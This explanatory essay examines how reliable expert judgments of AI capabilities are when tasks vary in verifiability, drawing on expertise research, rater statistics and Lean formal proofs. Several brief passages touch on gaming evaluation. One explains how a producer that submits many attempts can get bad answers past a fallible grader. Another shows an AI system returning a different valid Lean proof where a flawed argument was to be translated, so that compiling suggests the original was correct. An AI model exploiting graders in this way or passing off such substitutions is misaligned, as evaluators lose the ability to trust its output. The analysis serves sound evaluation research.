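# How reliable expert evaluations of AI capabilities are when tasks differ in how well they can be checked

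## What experts judge, and what makes a task checkable

In expert evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI), specialists judge what an AI system can do. Mathematicians, doctors, programmers and lawyers write the questions in AI tests, mark the answers, estimate how much a system helps people at work, and forecast what later systems will be able to do. Developers and governments act on the results. How far they should trust these results depends a good deal on the task, because some answers can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion, while judging others depends almost entirely on opinion.

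Anyone with a computer can run a given set of tests to check whether a program written by an AI system passes them. An expert's opinion adds nothing to that result, though a programmer can say whether the tests cover what the program's users need. Nobody can run a check on the claim that the same AI system will help society, which leaves open which people count, over how many years, and compared with what alternative. An economist who endorses that claim has to decide these things as well as judge whether the claim is true, and her judgment is most of the evidence for it.

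### The jobs that experts do

Some experts write the tasks and answer key for a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems). The answer key is the set of reference answers used to score a model. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* recalls how this worked for GPQA, a set of hard science questions from late 2023. Many experts reviewed each question and tried one another's, which showed that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. Where a task allows many good answers, experts instead write a rubric, a list of criteria with points. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 dialogues (about ten each) in HealthBench, a test built on medical conversations. Once the criteria are written, the marking can be done by other people or by an LLM judge (a language model that grades outputs in place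 of a person).

Experts may also review a test without grading any answers. *OfficeTown* (2026), which presents a benchmark of professional work, used 71 experts in eight fields. Their records cover 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 rubric criteria, and they made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria. They looked for unrealistic tasks, missing inputs and leaked answers. None of these decisions concerned an AI system's answer. A benchmark can therefore truthfully be described as expert-reviewed even if no expert has judged how well any AI system did on it.

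Grading is a separate job, and some projects divide it further. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) describe the method used by their employer, Forum AI. Senior practitioners explain in interviews how they judge a response, a small internal group turns the interviews into written standards, and a largely different pool of experts applies those standards to examples. A senior expert then rules on disputed items. The labelled examples are used to build and test an LLM judge.

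Other experts estimate effects. A senior engineer may say how many hours an AI tool saves her team, or a biologist may judge how much further a novice would get in a laboratory with a system's help. Both are estimating uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with AI help than without it. Forecasters put dates and probabilities on results that no system has reached yet. Some experts judge consequences for society, including whether a system has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards.

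Skill at one of these jobs may not carry over to another. A good physician with years of practice in treating patients may never have written criteria for a machine to apply. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, found that domain experts struggled with this task. They were helping to design criteria for an LLM judge before they fully understood the process, and they began to grasp what the judge was for only when they saw sample scores together with its explanations.

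### Verifiability, feedback and openness

Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can establish that an answer is correct without relying on opinion. It differs from how hard the answer is to find. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives sudoku as the simplest case, since a puzzle takes a long time to solve but the finished grid is trivial to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

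Wei also points out that people can make a task more checkable by doing some of the work in advance. A competition problem becomes trivial to mark once an answer key exists, and a program becomes easy to check once somebody has written tests with ample coverage. "Automatic" grading against a key therefore still relies on the expert who worked out the key, and if the expert made a mistake, the computer will apply it to every system it scores.

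Benchmark builders often set a strict standard for verifiability. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) asks for a program that is almost certain to detect errors and accept correct solutions, and tells task writers to reject anything with subjective grading, such as making a game more fun. This rule is sensible for getting clean scores, but it excludes a good part of what people do at work. *Benchmarking Real Work* gives this gap as the strongest reason not to infer much from trends on existing tests of long software tasks.

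Feedback is what an expert later learns about whether a judgement was right, and how soon they learn it. It can be poor even when a task is highly verifiable. Someone who writes an exam question with a single correct answer may never learn that the answer key was wrong, because nobody checked it. Feedback can also be good when a judgement cannot be checked at the time, as with a forecast whose result becomes clear on a known date. Feedback affects trust because experts who never learn of their errors have little chance to correct them, which is a central point in the theory of when experts become skilled.

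Openness is how many different answers to a task are acceptable, and how far its boundaries remain undefined. An open task can still be verifiable. Thousands of different programs can meet one specification, for example, and the same tests will check them all. A task with one true answer can also be hard to verify, since doctors may have no way of establishing whether a particular drug caused a particular patient's illness. *Benchmarking Real Work* similarly divides what it calls fuzzy tasks into those where the goal is unclear and those where the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether anyone has reached it.

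Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives part of this a mathematical form. Let X be the prompt and Y the target output. H(Y) is the total uncertainty about the output, and I(X;Y) is the amount of that uncertainty which the prompt removes. The "reliability ceiling" of the task is the ratio

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y),

and no model that sees only the prompt can exceed it, since processing the prompt cannot create information that the prompt lacks. The shortfall splits in two:

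1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u.

δ_r comes from information that exists but is missing from the prompt, and δ_u comes from standards that have no fixed value, such as a reader's taste. Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if both are zero, as with formal proofs or fully specified code. If only δ_r is positive, the task is ideally verifiable, and more information would settle it. In medical diagnosis, for example, more tests can help. If δ_u is positive, as in creative writing or open-ended advice, the task is unverifiable, and some gap remains however much information is added.

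The split between missing facts and missing standards also helps in thinking about experts. Two doctors may disagree because they lack a fact, such as a blood test result, or because they lack a shared standard, such as how to weigh comfort against length of life. But the formula measures only whether the question determines the answer, not how hard the answer is to check. The statement of an unsolved conjecture determines whether it is true, yet mathematicians may still spend months checking a proposed proof. Being "fully verifiable" in Majumdar's sense is therefore a weaker property than being easy to check reliably.

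### What "hard to verify" covers

Writers on AI often divide tasks into those that are easy to verify and those that are not. The easy-to-verify tasks are fairly uniform. Mochen Yang's *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) describes them as tasks where checking takes less effort than solving, and includes coding, mathematics and web search, since a person can run the code, pass the proof to a proof checker or click the link. (Clicking shows that the page exists, but the person has to read it to see whether it supports the claim.) The hard-to-verify tasks are more varied. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) puts complex applications in healthcare and business into one "hard-to-verify" class, on the grounds that evaluation there is expensive and slow, exact reference answers are usually lacking, and correctness is ambiguous.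 A task can have one of these problems without the others.

Some tasks are hard to check only because expert time is expensive. For example, a long written proof has a precise statement, and a specialist with enough weeks can usually reach a sound verdict, so paying for more expert time helps. Other tasks take a long time to resolve. In Wei's example, anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Money helps less here, and it is more useful to record the expert's judgement now and score it when the outcome is known. Other tasks, such as making a game more fun, have no agreed standard. Neither money nor waiting produces a correct answer, so a panel of experts can at most report honestly how their views are spread.

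Other tasks are unsafe to check. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues by a member of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving an untested drug to patients is very informative but may kill them, while an experiment in a petri dish is safe but may not track what doctors care about. The note is about research on keeping very capable AI systems under control, where the direct test would be to deploy a dangerous system and see what happens. Experts in that field have to judge from proxies instead, and it is also hard to check how well a proxy stands in for the real thing.

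Expert judgement can be good even without written criteria. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) separate "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria on which experts reliably agree, from "fuzzy" ones, which lack them. People judge some fuzzy tasks well. For example, they easily recognise a picture of a bus, though they cannot easily specify what makes it one. On other fuzzy tasks, which the paper calls "hard-to-supervise", human judgement is systematically flawed. Its historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that physicists widely accepted in the 19th century without supporting evidence.

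Bowkis and colleagues also observe that tasks that look crisp contain many judgement calls. When an AI agent searches another system for bad behaviour, the agent or the person directing it has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what happened. The final count of failures depends on all of those choices.

Finally, a task may look uncheckable only because the attempts are so bad. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* asked 12 models from a three-year span to reproduce an early AI-safety experiment, and counted how many of 14 requirements each attempt met. Graded pass or fail, almost every attempt failed until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. The earliest models produced hardly anything to grade. This is one task with one person's list of requirements, so it is more an illustration than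 a finding, but it gives some reason to doubt that verifiability is a fixed feature of a task.

The table below shows roughly how the three properties vary across eight common domains. The entries describe typical cases, and each row covers a lot of variation. Lean, in the top row, is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step.

| Domain | Verifiability | Feedback to the expert | Openness |
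|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof (in Lean) | Very high: a computer checks every step | Immediate | Many proofs acceptable, one fixed statement |
| Code | High, as far as the tests reach | Fast from tests, slow from faults in use | Many programs acceptable; the specification may have gaps |
| Written proof | Fair, at the price of specialists' time | Slow; some errors never surface | Many proofs acceptable, one fixed statement |
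| Exam questions | High, if the answer key is right | Weak for the key's author unless somebody audits it | Usually one answer |
| Clinical advice | Mixed: some points are factual, others turn on values | Partial and delayed, since patients recover or worsen for many reasons | Several acceptable answers |
| Research ideas | Low at the time of judging | Often years, sometimes never | Very high |
| Forecasts | None on the day, high once the question resolves | Delayed but definite | Low, if the question is precise |
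| Societal effects | Low: no untouched society exists for comparison | Years, and hard to interpret | Very high, including what counts as a benefit |

The table separates forecasts from research ideas, which a single scale from easy to hard would put side by side because nobody can verify either today. A precise forecast will later receive a score, so a forecaster who makes many of them builds up a record that others can inspect, while someone who ranks research ideas may work for a decade without such a record.

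### Agreement, reliability and validity

Researchers can compare an expert's judgement with the ground truth, the correct answer or outcome, where one exists. Where none is available, they usually report how far experts agree with one another. Agreement is evidence of reliability, which is how consistent ratings are when the same person or someone else judges the same work again. Validity is whether a rating measures what it is meant to measure. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford's AIMS lab, uses the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but wrong. A thermometer whose readings vary at random is neither reliable nor valid. Reliability is therefore necessary for validity but not sufficient.

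Raw agreement exaggerates reliability, because two graders will agree on some answers by luck. Suppose each of two graders passes 80 of 100 answers, and they give the same verdict on 80. If each had handed out passes at random at that rate, both would pass an answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance alone thus gives 68% agreement. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room that the graders actually filled:

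κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 ≈ 0.38.

The figure is so modest because the graders often disagreed about which answers were bad. They both passed 70 answers, both failed 10, and split on the other 20, so each grader passed half of the 20 answers that the other failed. That is more useful than "80% agreement" to anyone relying on these experts to catch bad answers. Kappa also depends on the pass rate. If each grader had passed only 50 answers, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6, so comparing kappas from studies with very different pass rates takes some care.

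Krippendorff's alpha extends the correction to any number of graders, to scales where small disagreements count less than large ones, and to data with missing ratings. The intraclass correlation serves a similar purpose for numerical scores, giving the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the pieces of work.

None of these coefficients can detect an error that the graders share. Two LLM judges that both favour whichever answer comes first will agree closely, as will two professors who both mistake length for depth. Adding more graders averages out random error but does not reduce a bias they share. A simple test for order bias is to swap the answers and see whether the verdict changes. Detecting most other biases requires a comparison with something outside the panel, which is often unavailable for open tasks.

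Low agreement is also ambiguous. It may come from careless graders or a badly worded rubric, which better training or wording would fix, or from what Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism", where competent people differ at a deep level about what a good answer is. Their procedure sends such cases to a larger group and, if that group cannot agree either, takes a majority vote. This is a practical way to get a label, but in the reference set that label looks the same as one on which every expert agreed. An LLM judge that reproduces it has matched only the majority view of a panel.

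## When theory predicts that expert judgement will be reliable

When an expert's verdict can't be checked against a correct answer, it helps to ask how the expert could have learned to judge well. Psychologists spent decades studying this question in nurses, stockbrokers, chess players and political analysts before there were capable AI systems to evaluate. They found that years of experience improve people's judgement in some jobs, but in others do little except make them more confident.

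### A regular environment, and practice with feedback

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they found that they mostly agreed. Klein had studied the commanders of fire crews, who usually thought of one plan, ran through it in their heads and acted on it, often with good results. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he remained sure that he could tell who would do well even after figures from the training school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing.

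Kahneman and Klein adopt the psychologist Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which a cue brings to mind a memory that contains the answer. This produces real skill only under two conditions. The environment must contain cues that regularly go with particular outcomes, which they call high validity. The person must also have enough opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. Nurses in intensive care for newborns met both conditions. Some could identify infants with a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, and researchers who questioned them closely found cues that were not yet in the medical literature. Stock traders lack the first condition. A share's price already reflects whatever public information would predict it, so traders can learn little from practice.

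Validity can be high even when individual outcomes are uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but good bets pay off over time and she can learn to recognise them.

An expert's confidence is a poor sign of whether the two conditions held, because people tend to feel sure when their evidence fits together, even if it is flimsy. Experts are also less consistent than they suppose. In one study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality-test profiles, and the researcher fitted a simple formula to each clinician's verdicts. On new cases the formula almost always beat the clinician it imitated, mainly because it weighed the same facts the same way every time. A review of 136 comparisons, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, found that mechanical rules beat clinicians in 63, matched them in 65 and did worse in 8. Kahneman and Klein warn against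 reading this as general incompetence, since most of these tasks offered only weak cues.

The two conditions apply to quick, intuitive judgement. A mathematician who works through a proof line by line relies less on intuition than someone who scores fifty essays in an afternoon. But she still uses it to decide which lines to recheck, so the theory is partly relevant to careful grading too.

### Task features, and kind and wicked learning

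Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, suggested that researchers disagreed about how good experts were because they had studied different kinds of work. Cognitive scientists, who had found experts impressive, had mostly studied static subjects such as physics, while decision researchers, who had found them poor, had mostly studied the prediction of human behaviour, as in clinical psychology. In his theory, competence depends on knowledge, temperament, thinking skills and good strategies, but it also requires a task with suitable characteristics.

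His review found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, mathematicians and accountants. It found poor performance among stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Experts tended to perform well when outcomes were predictable, tasks were repeated, feedback was available and the material did not change while they examined it. Being able to break the problem into parts also helped.

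Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the rule in professional life. Anyone who relies on an expert therefore needs to know how well that expert performs on the particular task.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth described learning environments as kind or wicked. In a kind environment, people repeatedly make similar judgements and soon get clear feedback. His example, quoted in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), is a meteorologist, who knows how weather systems develop, has plenty of current data and soon sees whether she was right. In a wicked environment, the feedback is missing, late or misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell Hogarth's case of an early 20th-century physician who believed he could sense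 which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands in between, so he infected them and took each new case as further evidence that he was right.

Misleading feedback is worse than none, because people learn the wrong lesson from it. AI evaluation could easily produce such feedback. For example, if a project pays graders according to how often they match the majority, the graders will learn to predict the majority, and their rising agreement scores will look like growing skill.

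In a later paper, quoted in Brooker's *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety* (2019), Hogarth and colleagues distinguish the setting in which people acquire information from the setting in which they apply it. They call the environment kind if the two match. Someone can thus learn in excellent conditions and still judge badly when she moves to different material.

### Tetlock's political experts

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2017, first published in 2005), Tetlock tested experts whose field offers few stable cues and slow feedback. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 of them (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). Collins describes the design in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. Each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining strength at the next election, and the expert divided ten points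 among them. The project ran for almost 20 years so that the predictions could be checked against what happened. Tetlock then scored calibration (whether events given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time) and discrimination (whether the expert gave high probabilities to events that happened and low ones to events that did not).

The experts had 12 years' experience on average, but their forecasts were only slightly more accurate than giving every outcome the same probability. They did much better than a group of undergraduates but worse than simple rules that projected the recent past forward. They were no more accurate within their own specialty than outside it. They were also overconfident. Tetlock said in an interview that events they called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Knowledge at Wharton).

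The design put the experts at somewhat of a disadvantage. They answered anonymously with nothing at stake, and Collins reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that hard questions with a narrow choice of answers make the equal-odds baseline look better. But neither point explains why specialists gained nothing from their specialty.

Later evidence suggests that Kahneman and Klein went too far in concluding from the study that long-term political forecasting is impossible. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 whose full 25-year term had ended by 2022. Forecasters gave the probability that particular countries would declare and test nuclear weapons, or that their borders would change. The score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome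 (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and other forecasters 0.092, a difference that chance could easily explain.

A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports that the nuclear specialists' lead grew at longer horizons, but acknowledges that most of the questions may have been easy. The groups were small: fifteen nuclear specialists and nine border specialists. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of doing well. The results still give some reason to think that "political forecasting", like auditing, mixes questions that have usable cues with questions that don't.

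Feedback seems to help as well. From 2011 to 2013, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament that scored forecasters on more than 200 questions. The winning team showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the scoring may be the reason. But the team also recruited good forecasters and trained them, so the effect of scoring is hard to isolate.

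### From human work to AI output

An examiner who has marked thousands of students' proofs has had a good deal of feedback on that work. When she grades an AI system's proofs, she applies what she learned from students' proofs, but it is an open question whether the two settings match.

A mathematics teacher who evaluates a language model's work draws on what she knows about both mathematics and students. Her mathematics still applies, since whether a series diverges doesn't depend on who wrote it down. Her experience with students can mislead her, because a model's errors need not occur where a person's would. She may have found that students who set up a problem elegantly seldom slip in the algebra, and so she reads their algebra quickly. But a language model can set up a problem elegantly and then get the algebra wrong, just as it can cite a nonexistent court case in perfect legal style.

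Suppose that students' polished answers are right 95% of the time and their clumsy ones 60% of the time. An examiner reasonably spends most of her time checking the clumsy ones. If an AI system writes only polished answers and 75% of them are right, the same habit will lead her to pass most of the wrong ones. Her marks may be perfectly consistent, and she won't notice the mistake while marking.

Research on auditors gives some support for looking at the parts of a judgement separately. *Experience Effects in Auditing* (Bonner, 1990) divides an audit judgement into components, including choosing which cues to attend to, and argues that knowledge of the specific task may help experienced auditors more with some components than with others. When experts grade AI output instead of human work, their choice of where to look probably suffers most, while their judgement of whether a given line is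 correct should suffer least. A rubric that makes them check every line would then help more with AI output than with human work. Experts who write test questions face a related problem, because they know what people find hard but can only guess what a machine will find hard.

Experts differ in how much feedback they get on AI output. Programmers who run AI-written code every day soon see many of its failures, and over a year they may learn where such code tends to break. A lawyer who scores AI memos for a benchmark and never hears of them again has no such feedback to learn from. Even good feedback goes out of date, because the material is not stable in Shanteau's sense: developers replace their systems every few months, and the new system may make different mistakes.

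The theory therefore predicts that a mid-career specialist who has used AI output and dealt with the consequences will judge it more reliably than a more eminent specialist who has not. Reputation is a weak substitute for that experience. When Burgman and McBride asked experts to predict how they and their peers would do on sets of questions, the experts ranked one another consistently, but the rankings were a poor guide to who did well. The advantage of experience with AI is still a prediction, which researchers could test by planting the same kinds of error in human and AI work and comparing how many are caught by experts with and without that experience.

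### Whether checking is easier than producing

Experts can grade work that they could not have done themselves if checking it is easier than producing it, and much of AI evaluation relies on this. Kahneman and Klein give two examples. Weaker chess grandmasters could not find the moves that Bobby Fischer or Garry Kasparov found, but could see that the moves were good when someone led them through the position. In the Remote Associates Test, people look for a word that goes with three others. Few people quickly find one for "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it.

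A completed sudoku grid proves that the puzzle has a solution, and the proof is short enough for a checker to follow in full. There may be no short proof that a puzzle has no solution. Many claims about AI output are negative in the same way. For example, one crash shows that a program has a fault, but no number of successful runs shows that it has none. An expert who has to certify that code is secure may therefore have more work to do than the system that wrote it.

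Long arguments are also harder to check reliably. A checker who judges each step correctly 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, has about a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of judging all 200 steps of an argument correctly. One missed error can be enough to invalidate the whole argument, while a false alarm only takes time to recheck.

When outcomes are delayed, as with a business strategy or a treatment plan, an expert has to predict them to decide whether to approve it. She is forecasting rather than checking, so Tetlock's results are the relevant evidence about how well she is likely to do.

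People also skip easy checks. When a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. It takes seconds to check that this would make the total $1.20, and that the right answer is 5 cents. Yet about half the students at Harvard, Princeton and MIT got this wrong, as did about 90% at somewhat less selective universities. Kahneman and Klein also cite evidence that human operators become more passive when an algorithm is in charge. A grader who has seen many correct AI answers in a row may well read the next one less carefully.

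Seeing an AI system's answer first can bias an expert's check of it. People who first consider whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 give much higher estimates than those who first consider $30,000. The estimates can differ by $35,000, half the difference between the two starting figures. An expert who sees an AI system's estimate before making her own is in a similar position, so writing hers down first is safer.

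Finally, the producer may be able to try many times. Suppose a grader wrongly passes one bad answer in ten, and her errors are independent. If the producer submits twenty different bad answers, the chance that she passes at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A grader who is accurate enough for ordinary work can therefore fail badly when someone searches for answers she will approve.

### What a panel can and cannot repair

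Evaluators often respond to these weaknesses by asking several experts. Averaging the experts' judgements helps when their errors point in different directions. Tetlock called experts who explain everything through one big idea "hedgehogs". Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of the individual hedgehogs, because their extreme mistakes partly balanced out.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain. Suppose each rating is the true quality of the work plus a random error, and let r be the reliability of one rater, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from quality. Averaging n raters leaves the variation in quality alone and divides the error variance by n. The reliability of the average is then

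R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

If the correlation between two experts' ratings is r = 0.4, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 1.2/1.8 = 0.67 for the average of three experts' ratings and 2.0/2.6 = 0.77 for the average of five. Reaching 0.9 takes fourteen experts, so the first few extra experts raise reliability much more than later ones do.

The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Experts who trained on the same textbooks, lack the same fact or follow the same faulty rubric will make some errors together. Let s² be the variance of one rater's error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two raters. The average of n errors has variance

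(1/n²)[ns² + n(n − 1)ρs²] = s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

As n grows, the second term approaches zero, leaving ρs². The table shows this effect for ρ = 0.3, alongside the reliability that the Spearman-Brown formula gives for r = 0.4.

| Raters | Reliability by Spearman-Brown (r = 0.4) | Error variance left if errors are independent | Error variance left if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 100% | 100% |
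| 3 | 0.67 | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.77 | 20% | 44% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 10% | 37% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1% | 31% |

At this correlation even an unlimited panel is worth only 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent experts.

The correlation ρ is also hard to estimate from the panel's scores alone. Researchers usually estimate r from how closely the raters' scores correlate, but a shared error raises that correlation just as real quality does. Suppose that 20% of the variance in each expert's scores comes from quality, 20% from a shared preference for long answers, and 60% from independent noise. Two experts' scores then correlate at 0.4, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of five experts a reliability of 0.77. But quality accounts for only 38% of the variance in that average (0.20 out of 0.52). As more experts are added, the calculated reliability approaches 1, while the share from quality stays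 below one half.

A panel that decides by majority vote can be less accurate than a single member. At the universities where 90% of students miss the bat-and-ball question, one student has a 10% chance of getting it right, but the chance that a majority of five students does is under 1%. All five would agree on the wrong answer 59% of the time, so a report on the panel would show excellent agreement even though its answer is usually wrong.

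Projects can make shared blind spots less likely by choosing experts with different training, and can keep them more independent by having them judge before seeing one another's verdicts. Burgman and McBride likewise recommend broadly defined groups, structured questions and feedback. Experts with different backgrounds also bring different information, which a simple average tends to underuse. Tetlock and colleagues report that in the American forecasting tournament, a method that pushed the pooled probabilities closer to 0 or 1 added about 35% to the accuracy of simple averaging. The forecasters could tune this method because each question eventually had an answer, but a panel that grades open-ended AI work usually has no record of correct answers to tune against.

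## Formal proofs: what a computer check settles and what it leaves to experts

A panel of experts can share a mistake, and a single expert reading a long argument will probably miss something. Mathematicians can avoid both problems when a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, because a computer can then check every step in the same way, however long the proof is. AI developers now publish Lean versions of some of their systems' most important proofs, and mathematicians have accepted results on that basis before they could follow the reasoning. They have good reason to give the check a lot of weight, but it covers less than people often assume.

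### What Lean checks

A small theorem is enough to show how this works. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, use the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In Lean, the statement could look like this:

`theorem cubic (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1`

The brackets introduce a real number x and the assumption that x ≥ −1, and the conclusion follows the last colon. The symbols take their meaning from definitions, most of which come from Mathlib, a large library that Lean's users share.

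The proof comes after the statement. Its author usually writes short instructions, which Lean expands into a full chain of elementary steps. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that each step applies a permitted rule to an axiom, a definition, an assumption or something it has already checked. If a single step fails, Lean rejects the proof. One proof that passes uses the factorisation

x³ − x² − x + 1 = (x − 1)²(x + 1).

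The square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x ≥ −1, so the product cannot be negative either.

An author can get Lean to accept a theorem without proving it, either by writing the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, or by adding an axiom that might be as strong as the theorem. Both are easy to catch. Lean prints a warning for "sorry", and a single command lists the axioms a theorem depends on, so an expert only has to recognise the standard ones. A fault in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, is possible but unlikely, and anyone worried about it can run a separately written checker on the same proof.

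These checks leave very little doubt that the conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions, even when the Lean proof is millions of lines long, as some recent ones are.

### What the check leaves to people

Lean cannot detect when a formal statement differs from what its author meant. If someone typed 1 ≤ x instead of −1 ≤ x in the example above, Lean would accept essentially the same proof, but the theorem would no longer cover the numbers between −1 and 1.

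Such mistakes can also go unnoticed in definitions. Bastounis and colleagues define a number as the least n for which the equation x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution. But the Mathlib function that finds the least member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, so Lean treats the missing number as 0 and accepts a theorem about it. A specialist in Lean would know to look for this problem, which a specialist in the mathematics might miss.

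This has caused trouble in practice. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with about 45,000 verified declarations. In an online discussion that Bastounis and colleagues quote, one Lean user looked at a book in which Meta counted 56% of the target statements as formalised, and could not find one without a fatal error. Another user reported that in algebraic geometry the system had proved exactly the results already in Mathlib and failed on everything else. These comments cover only a small part of the project, but they describe errors that people found quickly after Meta's own checks for faithful translation, done mainly with other AI systems, had missed them.

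Autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates ordinary mathematical text into Lean, raises the further question of whether the Lean proof uses the same argument as the written one. Bastounis and colleagues tested this by giving a wrong proof of the theorem about the cubic to ChatGPT, running OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. According to this proof, the polynomial has the root −1 twice and the root 1 once, so it equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and both factors are nonnegative when x ≥ −1. At x = 0, however, the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. The factor x − 1 is also negative there, so the argument would fail even if the factorisation were correct.

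They asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean. It found the right multiplicities of the roots and returned a correct proof, which compiled (that is, Lean accepted the code). Someone who knew only that the "translation" had compiled could easily conclude, wrongly, that the written proof was correct. Given a correct proof of another theorem, about matrices, the chatbot again returned a valid proof that used a different argument.

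The usual procedure makes this likely. An AI system writes an attempt, Lean checks it, and the system revises it until Lean accepts it. This loop doesn't test whether the attempt still follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different one.

People also have to judge whether a theorem is new and worth knowing, since Lean accepts any valid proof, whether it shows that 1 + 1 = 2 or settles a famous problem.

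### OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the smooth motion of a fluid can break down. In the proof, a smooth external force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid forms a vortex that shrinks and speeds up without limit, although the fluid's total energy stays finite. The official problem has four versions, of which A and B state that the motion stays smooth and C and D state that it can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. About 10,000 AI agents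 running on an unreleased model found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

At first, outsiders could not check the proof themselves. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, reported that day that OpenAI had described the result on a press call but had not published the proof. OpenAI soon posted both the paper and the Lean code, so anyone could run the check, as The Next Web noted in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

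Most of the confidence in the result came from that check. Howlett (2026) wrote in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" correctness, and Quanta Magazine also attributed mathematicians' confidence to the formal check. Two weeks later, in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the code had compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. They were still struggling to understand the 166-page paper, so their consensus was mostly a judgement about the Lean code and is little evidence of whether the paper's own reasoning is sound.

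They had learned little from the paper. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Gómez-Serrano complained that it did not distinguish the important parts from the routine ones, though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it terribly written. Buckmaster was not neutral, since he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems and he alleged that OpenAI had learned of their approach, which OpenAI denied. But Maynard and Gómez-Serrano made much the same complaint.

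This complaint matters because mathematicians wanted more than a yes-or-no answer, and a correct theorem does not provide new tools until somebody understands why it is true. Buckmaster said a deeper understanding of the equations would probably give researchers new tools for studying complicated flows and, in time, better models of turbulence and aircraft lift.

### How the paper and the Lean code differ

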